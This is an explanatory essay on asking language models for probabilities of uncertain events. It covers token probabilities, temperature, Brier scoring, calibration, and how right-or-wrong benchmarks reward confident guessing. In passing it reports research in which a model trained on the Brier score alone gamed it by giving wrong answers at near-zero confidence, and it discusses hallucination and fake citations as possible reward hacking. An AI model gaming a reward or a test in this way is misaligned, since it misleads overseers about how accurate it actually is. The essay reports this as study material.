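# Language models as oracles: asking for probabilities of uncertain events instead of single answers

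## Language models, oracles and forecasts

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and it is the central component of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose that in January a user asks one of these assistants whether the central bank will cut rates in March. The assistant might reply "Yes", or it might give a probability of 65% and explain that a high inflation reading in February would lower it to perhaps 40%, while a jump in unemployment would raise it. The same model can produce either reply, depending largely on how the user words the question. A user who asks for a probability is using the model to estimate how likely an event is instead of to get a single answer, and can later check the estimate, along with many others like it, against what happened.

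Research on the second use is fairly young. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, trace it to ForecastQA, a 2021 set of 10,392 multiple-choice questions on which the language models of the time did much worse than people. They describe the hope behind this research, which is that a system trained to predict the next word might also be able to predict the next event.

### How a language model produces text

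*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In its example, the words so far are "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 gives "all", a number from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", and so on. The program then adds the chosen word to the phrase and runs the model again, repeating these steps thousands of times to write a long essay. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" from the original phrase is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the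 probability the model assigns to each candidate is its token probability.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. In pre-training, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts these strengths whenever the network predicts the next token badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network acquires a good deal of knowledge in the process, because knowledge helps it predict. For example, it must have learned some arithmetic to put a high probability on the right word after "The square root of 4 is". Jurafsky and Martin give similar examples for facts about authors and flowers.

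The same mechanism explains why a text predictor answers questions. Training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Given "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and a marker that an answer comes next, a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, after "Charles", to "Darwin".

Pre-training produces a network that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant in post-training, for which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, they can reward correct answers directly. A question about the future can be checked in the same way, but only after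 the event. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they reply. Developers then often put a scaffold around the model, a program that makes it search the web, split up a question or combine several attempts. Forecasters need such a program more than most users do, because the model's pre-training data stops at some date and the February inflation figures may well come after it.

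A language model computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and its answer is a draw from that distribution. It can also be run as a deterministic answer generator, which gives the same answer to the same question every time. Suppose that, after the question about the central bank, a model gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.65 and "No" 0.35. A user who asks a hundred times will see "Yes" about 65 times, but a user who asks once can't tell whether the model gave the answer a probability of 0.65 or 0.99. The 0.65 is also a probability about text, and it may differ from the stated probability, which is the figure the model writes when someone asks it for one.

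Operators control the amount of variation with a setting called temperature. Before the draw, the program turns the network's raw score s(w) for each token w into a probability. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides show where the temperature T enters:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens. At T = 1 the 0.65 and 0.35 stay as they are. At T = 0.5 "Yes" rises to about 0.78, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.58. As T approaches zero the likeliest token takes everything, and the program simply picks it each time, which is known as greedy decoding. The slides also show why operators seldom draw from the full distribution without some restriction. Greedy decoding continues "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling can wander into "accordion Tuesday gravel". A common compromise is to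 sample only from the likelier tokens.

Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to identical questions. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". He traced the variation to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition slightly affects the sum, and on a shared server that order changes with how many other requests the machine is processing. When he fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were identical. Models that write long chains of thought are more affected, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical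 Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because a tiny difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning. This matters for forecasts because the figure usually comes at the end of that reasoning. Exact repeatability makes the model slower, and getting the same "Yes" every time to a question about a rate cut does not make the cut any more certain.

### Senses of "oracle"

An oracle is a system that people consult about uncertain things, but the word has a long history, and several of its other meanings are confusing here.

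The oldest sense of "oracle" is religious. At Delphi in ancient Greece, a priestess gave answers that visitors believed came from the god Apollo. In the best-known story, the oracle tells Croesus, king of Lydia, that a great empire will fall if he crosses the river Halys. He crosses, and his own empire falls. Nobody had settled beforehand which empire the prophecy meant, so the defeat of either side would have fulfilled it.

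Computer scientists took the word from Turing (1938), *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which imagines a computing machine with access to "a kind of oracle as it were", some unspecified means of solving a class of mathematical problems. The machine runs normally until it enters a special state. The oracle then determines whether the formula in question has a certain property, and the machine moves to one of two further states depending on the answer. Turing said only that the oracle "cannot be a machine" and did not describe its nature further. Theorists still use oracles to study what would be computable if the solutions to some hard problem were given. These oracles are always right by definition, so there is no reason to ask them for probabilities.

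Writing about AI safety uses "oracle" in another sense. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines "Oracle AI" as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The definition doesn't specify how often the answers are right or whether they are probabilities. The paper examines whether people could control such a system if it became far more intelligent than they are. A more recent proposal in this tradition, the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), includes probabilities in its design. The term also has narrower technical uses, such as the "activation oracles" in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which are models that answer questions about the internal workings of another language model.

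In forecasting, the oracle is a language model that someone uses only to answer questions about the world, and that answers with probabilities. It answers questions as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's system does, but it isn't assumed to be highly intelligent, and unlike Turing's oracle, it can be wrong. In other settings, the same model may write code or book flights.

The word "judge" can also mislead. Engineers often have one language model grade another's output, for instance by scoring two draft summaries and choosing the better one, and they call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader can read everything it has to assess. A model asked about the March rate decision has to judge an event that has not happened yet, so even careful reading can't settle the answer. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

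### Forecasting questions and how to score them

A forecasting question asks about an event and includes a date and a rule for deciding what happened. "Will the central bank cut rates in March?" is nearly a forecasting question, but its writer still needs to specify the bank, which of its interest rates counts, and how the question will be decided if the bank postpones its meeting. The question's resolution is the later decision, under the rule, about whether the event happened.

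Many of the questions researchers ask models come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events. A "Yes" contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks a rate cut has a 70% chance expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she has a reason to buy at 65 cents, and her buying pushes the price up. Observers therefore read a price of 65 cents as a probability of about 65%, with some caution where few people trade. Prophet Arena, a test of language models by Yang and colleagues, uses these markets. It divides a broad event, such as who will win the 2025–26 NBA championship, into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the Boston Celtics will win." The 2025 results cover 1,367 resolved events containing 72,136 propositions, and the researchers used market prices as a competing forecast. Trading fees can keep the "Yes" and "No" prices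 from adding up to exactly 1, so the researchers rescale the prices first.

Other tests add questions that a program writes from databases. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, combines market questions with ones generated from economic, financial and conflict data. According to Epoch AI, it compares models with the general public and with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, and they are the most common human standard in discussions of how good the models are.

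A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster with no special information about a case can start from the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened in the past. If the bank has cut rates at 12 of its last 60 meetings, the base rate is 20%, and the forecaster then adjusts the estimate from there for reasons particular to this March. Researchers also refer to base rates in their prompts to models. One prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert forecaster, recall relevant recent events and finish with a number between 0 and 1, and to "pick the base rate" if it cannot answer.

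There are two common ways to assess these probabilities. One is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Calibration applies to a set of forecasts rather than a single one, and measuring it takes many forecasts. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. For example, one who gave a 20% chance of a cut before every meeting of the bank would be well calibrated if the bank continued to cut at about 20% of its meetings, but these forecasts would not help distinguish meetings that end in a cut from those that do not.

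The Brier score takes account of that difference too. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result; then average over all the questions. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
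| The central bank cuts rates in March | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| The dock strike ends by Friday | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Parliament passes the budget this month | 0.90 | 0 | 0.8100 |

The average is about 0.324. Putting 0.50 on every question would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did worse than that despite leaning the right way on two of the three questions. Nearly all of the error came from the budget question. Had the forecaster given it 0.70, the squared difference would have been 0.49 and the average about 0.218. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster expects to do best by reporting the probabilities it believes. ForecastBench publishes its results on a converted scale, the Brier Index, where higher scores are better, 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

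### Three claims about models as judges

Arguments for using language models in this way tend to combine three claims. The first is that a model's confidence should be calibrated, so that events it gives a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time. The second is that it should revise its probabilities when evidence arrives, in the right direction and by the right amount. The third, the human-imitation framing, is that developers should build systems that handle uncertainty as superforecasters do and measure them against such people. This third claim is easily accepted along with the other two. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), for example, tested fairly small models and concluded that they were "far from human-like in belief updating". That may well be a fault, but in principle a system could also differ from humans because it updates better than they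 do. Bengio and colleagues also want probabilities and an explicit treatment of uncertainty, but they would train their system to explain the world, not to imitate or please people.

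## The case for giving a probability instead of an answer

The argument for asking a model for a probability has four premises. Many questions have no settled answer when someone asks them. A bare answer leaves out how likely it is to be right, which decisions depend on. A scoring rule can reward a forecaster for reporting the probability it actually holds. The usual way of grading language models instead rewards confident guesses. This last premise is the most disputed.

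### Questions that are still open

When a shipper asks in March whether a consignment will arrive by 10 April, nobody can look up the answer. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) start from this problem in *Introducing FORECAST*, which presents 2,256 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They argue that a completely certain forecast is poor even if it proves correct, because it ignores uncertainty that existed at the time.

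Even a good forecaster can't know in March whether the consignment will arrive in time, although one of the two plain answers will turn out to be right. If 100 consignments each have a 30% chance of being late, a forecaster who answers "on time" for all of them will be right about 70 times, but can't tell beforehand which 30 or so will be late.

Many questions people put to language models do have settled answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model learned, and a web search might remove it, whereas no search can remove the uncertainty about the consignment. In both cases, someone deciding whether to rely on the answer needs the chance that it is right,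 so the case for giving a probability extends somewhat beyond forecasting.

### What a bare answer leaves out

Suppose a shipper can insure against late arrival for 10, and an uninsured late shipment costs her 60. Assume the insurance covers the whole loss. If p is the probability of lateness, going uninsured costs 60p on average, while insuring always costs 10. Insurance is therefore cheaper on average when 60p is more than 10, or when p is above 1/6 (about 17%).

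Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that the shipment will be late. Asked for a single answer, it gives the likelier one, "No", so the shipper goes without cover and faces an expected cost of 18 instead of 10. Over 100 such shipments she loses about 1,800 instead of paying 1,000, even though the model is right about 70 times. If the estimate were 3%, the model would also answer "No", but going without cover would then be the better choice, with an expected loss of only 1.8. She can't tell from the answer whether the estimate was 30% or 3%.

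The threshold is the price of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, so it varies between users. A second shipper, who would lose only 15 from a delay, has a threshold of 2/3 and does better without cover at the same 30%. Both shippers can make the right choice from that one probability, which no single yes or no would allow.

The shipper could instead tell the model both costs and ask whether to buy cover. A good model would answer "Yes", and she wouldn't need a probability. People do use assistants this way, and it can work. But the advice still depends on a probability, and if the model doesn't report it, she can't check it against later outcomes or reuse it when the price of cover rises to 20 and the threshold to 1/3.

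There is also some evidence that models apply thresholds badly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) showed small open models a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and gave them a rule for when to submit it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, twelve versions of four models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models scored 0.31 and 0.46. All of these models are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about those systems. Still, comparing a probability with a threshold takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to leave that step to the model.

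### Why honesty earns the best score

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, and the proof is short. Let p be the forecaster's credence and q the figure it states. It expects the event to happen with probability p, in which case the squared difference is (1−q)², and not to happen with probability 1−p, in which case it is q². The score it expects is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p)

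The forecast q does not affect p(1−p). The other term, (q−p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the forecaster's credence. For a credence of 0.30, the expected score is 0.21 with a forecast of 0.30, 0.25 with a forecast of 0.50 and 0.30 with a forecast of 0.

Some other reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected score would be p + (1−2p)q, which is smallest at q = 0 for any p below one half. A forecaster who thought lateness 30% likely would then get the best expected score by stating 0%, which amounts to the same "No" that cost the shipper money.

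The Brier score is also directly connected to decisions like hers. Moon notes, citing work by Schervish from 1989, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of simpler scores, each concerning a single threshold. Suppose many shippers would each lose 1 from a delay. The price of cover, t, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them, and each buys cover if the stated probability of delay, q, is above her own t. If the shipment is on time, the average cost across all the shippers is q²/2. If it is late, the premiums still average q²/2, and the share who went without cover, 1−q, lose 1 each. The total is q²/2 + 1 − q, which equals 1/2 + (1−q)²/2. Apart from the fixed 1/2, which no forecast could avoid, the average cost in either case is half the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 if late, 0 if on time). A forecaster that improves its Brier score therefore saves users money on average,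 even without knowing their stakes.

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score. A contestant who wins a prize only for coming first has some reason to exaggerate, because bold forecasts are more likely to finish at the very top, as well as at the bottom. The proof also assumes that someone else has fixed the event. A model that chooses both an answer and its confidence in that answer can score almost perfectly by giving wrong answers at close to 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this pattern, with accuracy below 1%, after training on the Brier score alone. The model can't do this when the question fixes the event, for example by naming a consignment and a date.

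### Calibration and information

A Brier score can be split into parts, which shows why calibration alone is a modest achievement. Group the forecasts by the figure stated. Group k contains n of the N forecasts, all with the stated probability q, and the event happened in a fraction f of them. Let b be the base rate over all N. Then

Brier score = average of (q−f)² − average of (f−b)² + b(1−b)

where each average runs over the groups and weights them by n/N. The first term measures miscalibration. Statisticians call the second term "resolution", a different use of the word from the resolution of a question. It is large when the forecaster separates cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare, and it lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty inherent in the set of questions, which is the same for every forecaster.

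For the central bank that cut rates at 12 of 60 meetings, the inherent uncertainty is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Here are four invented forecasters:

| Stated probabilities | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 before every meeting | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0 before every meeting | 0.040 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.50 before 20 meetings (10 cuts), 0.05 before 40 (2 cuts) | 0 | 0.045 | 0.115 |
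| 0.90 before the same 20, 0 before the other 40 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.170 |

The first row is the calibrated but uninformative forecaster from earlier, whose resolution is 0. The forecaster in the last row identifies the risky meetings exactly as well as the one above it, but scores worse than the base rate because its probabilities are too extreme. This is comparatively easy to fix, because anyone who has its record can read "0.90" as 0.50 from then on. No such adjustment can extract information from a constant forecast of 0.20.

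### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Few of the tests that developers compete on use anything like the Brier score. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right should guess, since the guess is worth 0.1 marks on average. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, though possibly less than it gave an answer rated fair that contained invented facts. A model that always guesses therefore tends to score higher than an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure, and developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores.

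"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the first errors to pre-training, which produces some even from perfectly accurate text because a fact such as an obscure birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper predicts that a model straight out of pre-training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper uses grading to explain only why later training, which could have replaced these errors with "I don't know", has not done so.

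*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), which expands an earlier version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but if each correct answer earned one mark and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −56 per 100 questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the instructions made clear that guessing could not lower the score, GPT-5-mini guessed too and did slightly better than o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

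Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t), where t is a threshold the examiner chooses. A model whose chance of being right is c expects

c − (1−c) × t/(1−t) = (c−t)/(1−t)

which is positive exactly when c is above t. It should answer if its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise decline. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, at 0.75 it is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, and the rule reduces to ordinary marking. The underlying idea is old: Moon traces the optimal rule for declining to answer to Chow in 1970. The new element is telling the model what the penalty is.

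Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects whether a safeguard appears worthwhile. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When each wrong answer lost one point, however, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Once the instructions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. With one exception, the models also declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know".

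For forecasting, a confidence threshold gives the shipper only part of the information she needs. Suppose the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident (t = 0.75). If it gives on-time arrival a 70% chance, it should decline to answer. The shipper then learns only that the model puts the chance of lateness somewhere between 25% and 75%. The examiner would have to repeat the question at many thresholds to find the model's estimate, but could get it in one step by asking for the probability.

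### Disputes over the explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject Kalai and colleagues' account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal way to detect that it lacks the facts. In their view, better marking might change the style of its output, but only an outside system that checks claims against a store of established facts could remove the errors.

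This goes too far, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce such words, but they think it would only be imitating a pattern, with no access to what it knows. The behaviour of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests otherwise. Its error rate fell steeply as its confidence rose (a correlation of −0.97 across bands of confidence), and it declined more often when its confidence was low. It did not give that confidence full weight, since a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold the researchers set.

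A narrower criticism seems to me harder to answer, if only because it asks for an experiment nobody had run.

 

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering rather than declining, but don't separate them empirically. The *Nature* experiment doesn't separate them either, because it varies the instructions given to finished models, not the rewards used in training. The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple choice, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes, where a random pick among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average even if the model knows nothing. On an open question, a guess gains something only if the model has some idea of the answer.

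Stating the threshold may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. When Moon added a line telling the small models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the share of questions they declined rose from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 then lowered that share by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold, so a high rate of "I don't know" is poor evidence that a model is taking its confidence into account.

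### What benchmarks reward in late 2026

Some tests now discourage guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers relative to declining, and justifies this by how useful a model would be in real use. The ranking of models depends on the measure. In the autumn 2026 results for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right and mostly declined the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which sets correct answers against wrong ones.

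The test makes up 15% of the firm's main index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. With these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right, gets 10% wrong and declines 30%, one more guess raises its index score only if the guess has more than about a 65% chance of being right. If only accuracy counted, any chance of being right would justify a guess. But another 10% of the index comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions with ordinary right-or-wrong marking, and none of the nine tests in the index scores a stated probability. Developers who optimise for the index therefore have a reason to teach a model when to decline, but not to teach it to distinguish a 30% chance from a 3% chance.

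### False precision, misreading and missing reasons

A second run of the same model might give 25% or 35% instead of 30%, so the figure can look more precise than it is. An error of this size usually does little harm. Being five points off adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, and the shipper should buy cover at any of the three figures. An error changes her decision only if it moves the estimate across her threshold, and near the threshold the two choices cost almost the same. At a true risk of 15%, for example, buying cover costs 10 and going without costs 9 on average. A bare "No" is more falsely precise than a figure like 30%, because she may take it to mean that the risk is zero.

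The worry is stronger when the probability has no track record. Moon used questions with known answers to correct the small models' confidence, then let a program answer only when the corrected confidence passed a threshold. Corrections learned from one set of trivia questions failed on another, where the program with a threshold of 0.75 did worse than one that never answered. A model's record on interest rates may likewise be a poor guide to how much to trust a 30% probability it gives for a shipping event.

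Users can also misread a sound probability. Some will take a 30% chance of a late shipment to mean "no", and then call the forecast wrong when the shipment is late. Kalai and colleagues mention users who disregard low-confidence warnings, and think that in many applications a model would do better to withhold a doubtful answer than to attach a low probability to it. Withholding is sensible when the doubtful answer is a fact such as someone's birthday, but it helps less with a forecast, where the low probability may be the useful part. A model can word the forecast so that it is harder to mistake for "no", such as "about three in ten shipments like this one arrive late".

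de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, makes a more practical complaint. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, and he argues that decision makers find it hard to use the probability of one outcome on its own. They also need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so. The shipper's case bears him out. Suppose the 30% depends on a dockworkers' vote that could go either way, with a 55% risk of lateness if they strike and 5% if they don't. If she can still buy cover after the vote, she should wait. Half the time she will pay 10 for cover, and half the time she will go without at an expected cost of 3, for an average of 6.5 instead of 10. A bare 30% would have led her to buy at once. This is a good reason to ask for an explanation along with the number, but the explanation can't replace it, because the calculation uses three probabilities where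 the earlier one used a single figure.

### Hedges, ranges and abstention

A model can convey doubt without giving a probability. Kalai and colleagues mention hedging, leaving out details and asking questions, and note that explicit probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain" of a particular birthday. For a birthday the model has never seen, "I don't know" is a better answer. The model can also give a vaguer answer that is more likely to be true, such as "sometime in autumn". Verbal hedges suit conversation, but the shipper can't compare "probably not" with 1/6, and nobody can compute a Brier score from it without first deciding what probability the phrase stands for.

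A range carries more information. From "between 5% and 55%", she could tell that something important is still unknown, though not that it is the dockworkers' vote. If she had to decide at once, only the average would matter, which is 30% if the two risks are equally likely. The width of the range matters when she can wait or find out more. If the range had been 20% to 40%, she would have bought cover at either end, so waiting for the vote would have gained her nothing.

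Abstention works best when the user can consult another source, such as a reference book or a colleague. It also leaves the system's designer to set the threshold for answering, without knowing what a delay would cost the user. The shipper has to decide whether to buy the cover, and if the model withholds its 30% estimate because its confidence is too low, she has to guess.

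## Which number counts as the model's probability

When the shipper asks a model how likely her shipment is to be late, at least four numbers could serve as the answer: the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes", the probability it states, the share of "Yes" answers when she repeats the question, and a separate program's estimate based on the model's output or internal activity. These numbers can differ widely for the same model and question, and whether any of them is a belief is a separate question.

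### How to obtain each number

To read a token probability, a researcher asks a yes-or-no question and inspects the model's distribution over the first token of the answer. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.27, "No" has 0.63, and all other tokens total 0.10. The experiments in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) rescale the first two to add up to 1, which here gives "Yes" 0.27/0.90, or 0.30. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies the same step to the letters A to D in multiple-choice questions. Rescaling ignores openings such as "It", even though "It should arrive on time" would also answer the question. For longer answers, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* averages the probabilities of all the tokens, so the result also depends on how predictable the wording is.

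Getting a model to state a probability takes only a prompt, but the prompt's wording can affect how useful the number is. Some researchers ask for a number from 0 to 1, others for a whole number from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to separate a 3% chance of lateness from an 8% one. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that asking a model to spread probabilities adding up to 1 over all the candidate answers improved Brier scores on several sets of questions, but made them worse for one small model on olympiad mathematics. The user also has to check what the figure refers to. If a model is asked whether something will be late and answers "No, 80% confident", it is giving a 20% chance of lateness. One prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* asks for a probability and then for the model's confidence in that probability, and the second figure isn't the chance of any event.

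A probability that a model states can be consistent across runs and still be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to distribute probability across 300 airports a traveller might fly to. Each model's most likely destinations became stable after a few runs. Yet Llama models of different sizes named the same five most likely destinations less than 13% of the time, and the choice of model affected the probabilities more than the wording of the prompt did.

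To get a sampled share, the user asks the question perhaps 50 times at temperature 1 and counts the answers. If the answer is a single word, the share is only a rough estimate of the token probability. When that probability is 0.30, the share from 50 runs will typically be off by about six percentage points. Sampling is more informative when the model reasons before it answers. Once a chain of thought has reached "so the shipment will probably be late", the token "Yes" may be almost certain, even if the reasoning was weak. The share across many runs shows how often the reasoning reaches that conclusion.

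The separate program may be a calibrator, which corrects a figure using the model's record, or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to numbers inside the network. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fitted a probe to the last layer of a model, using questions where they knew whether its answer was right. They also trained a second language model for the same job. Some calibrators, such as the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, are built specifically for forecasts. All of these programs must learn from questions with known outcomes, and a correction learned on one kind of question may fail on another, as Moon's did.

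### A die that lands on 4

A die clearly shows how far these numbers can diverge, because everyone knows the right probabilities. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts about chance, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a Shakespeare play. Each prompt had a plain version and a version with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random", and both told the model to reply only with the result. They ran each version five times and recorded the token probabilities, which the companies provide for the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

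Here are some of their results for the versions that specified a fair or random choice. The last two columns give the average probability of the answer the model produced.

| Prompt | Correct probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
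| Month and day | 0.0027 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both rolled a 4 in all ten runs across both versions of the prompt. Adding the word "fair" lowered GPT-4.1's probability for the text "4" only from 0.96 to 0.92, and raised DeepSeek-Chat's from 0.3 to 0.59. But Toney-Wails and Wails found that both models described the correct distributions when they wrote about these situations in conversation. GPT-4.1 could therefore put 92% on the text "4" and still give each face a 1/6 chance.

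The 92% is a good forecast of what GPT-4.1 will write but a poor forecast of whether a fair die will land on 4. For the die, its expected squared difference from the outcome is about 0.71, compared with 0.14 for a forecast of 1/6. Repeating the question doesn't help, because the share of 4s among the answers approaches 92%.

Toney-Wails and Wails, who tested only two models, both since superseded, with five runs per prompt, treat the mismatch as a fault. It is a fault if the user wants the model to simulate dice. A better simulator would put a probability of 1/6 on each number, so its token probabilities would match the event probabilities. But that match would depend on the request to imitate a die. Someone who asks for the best guess about the next roll of a loaded die wants the most likely face every time.

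### What each stage of training rewards

Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that token probabilities should not be used as probabilities of events. Their main reason is that different stages of training and different uses of a model call for different distributions over the same words.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers mention heads in 80% of the tosses they describe. In pre-training, the ideal model matches the text, so its token probability for "heads" is 0.80. Text often differs from the world in this way. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

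Now suppose post-training rewards the model for predicting tosses correctly. Always answering "heads" earns the reward 60% of the time. Answering "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time earns it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of the time. The probability of "heads" that maximizes reward is therefore 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so the resulting probability can fall between the frequency in text and 1. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match a collection of helpful replies, and the frequency of an answer in those replies needn't match the frequency of the event either.

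None of these targets is the coin's 60% probability of heads. Token probabilities would match it if the training text consisted of faithful reports by people who had seen the tosses, but most text is not like that. But if the user asks for the probability of heads, "60%" is the correct answer, and training that rewards correct answers favors that output. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the model predicts a distribution instead of an outcome.

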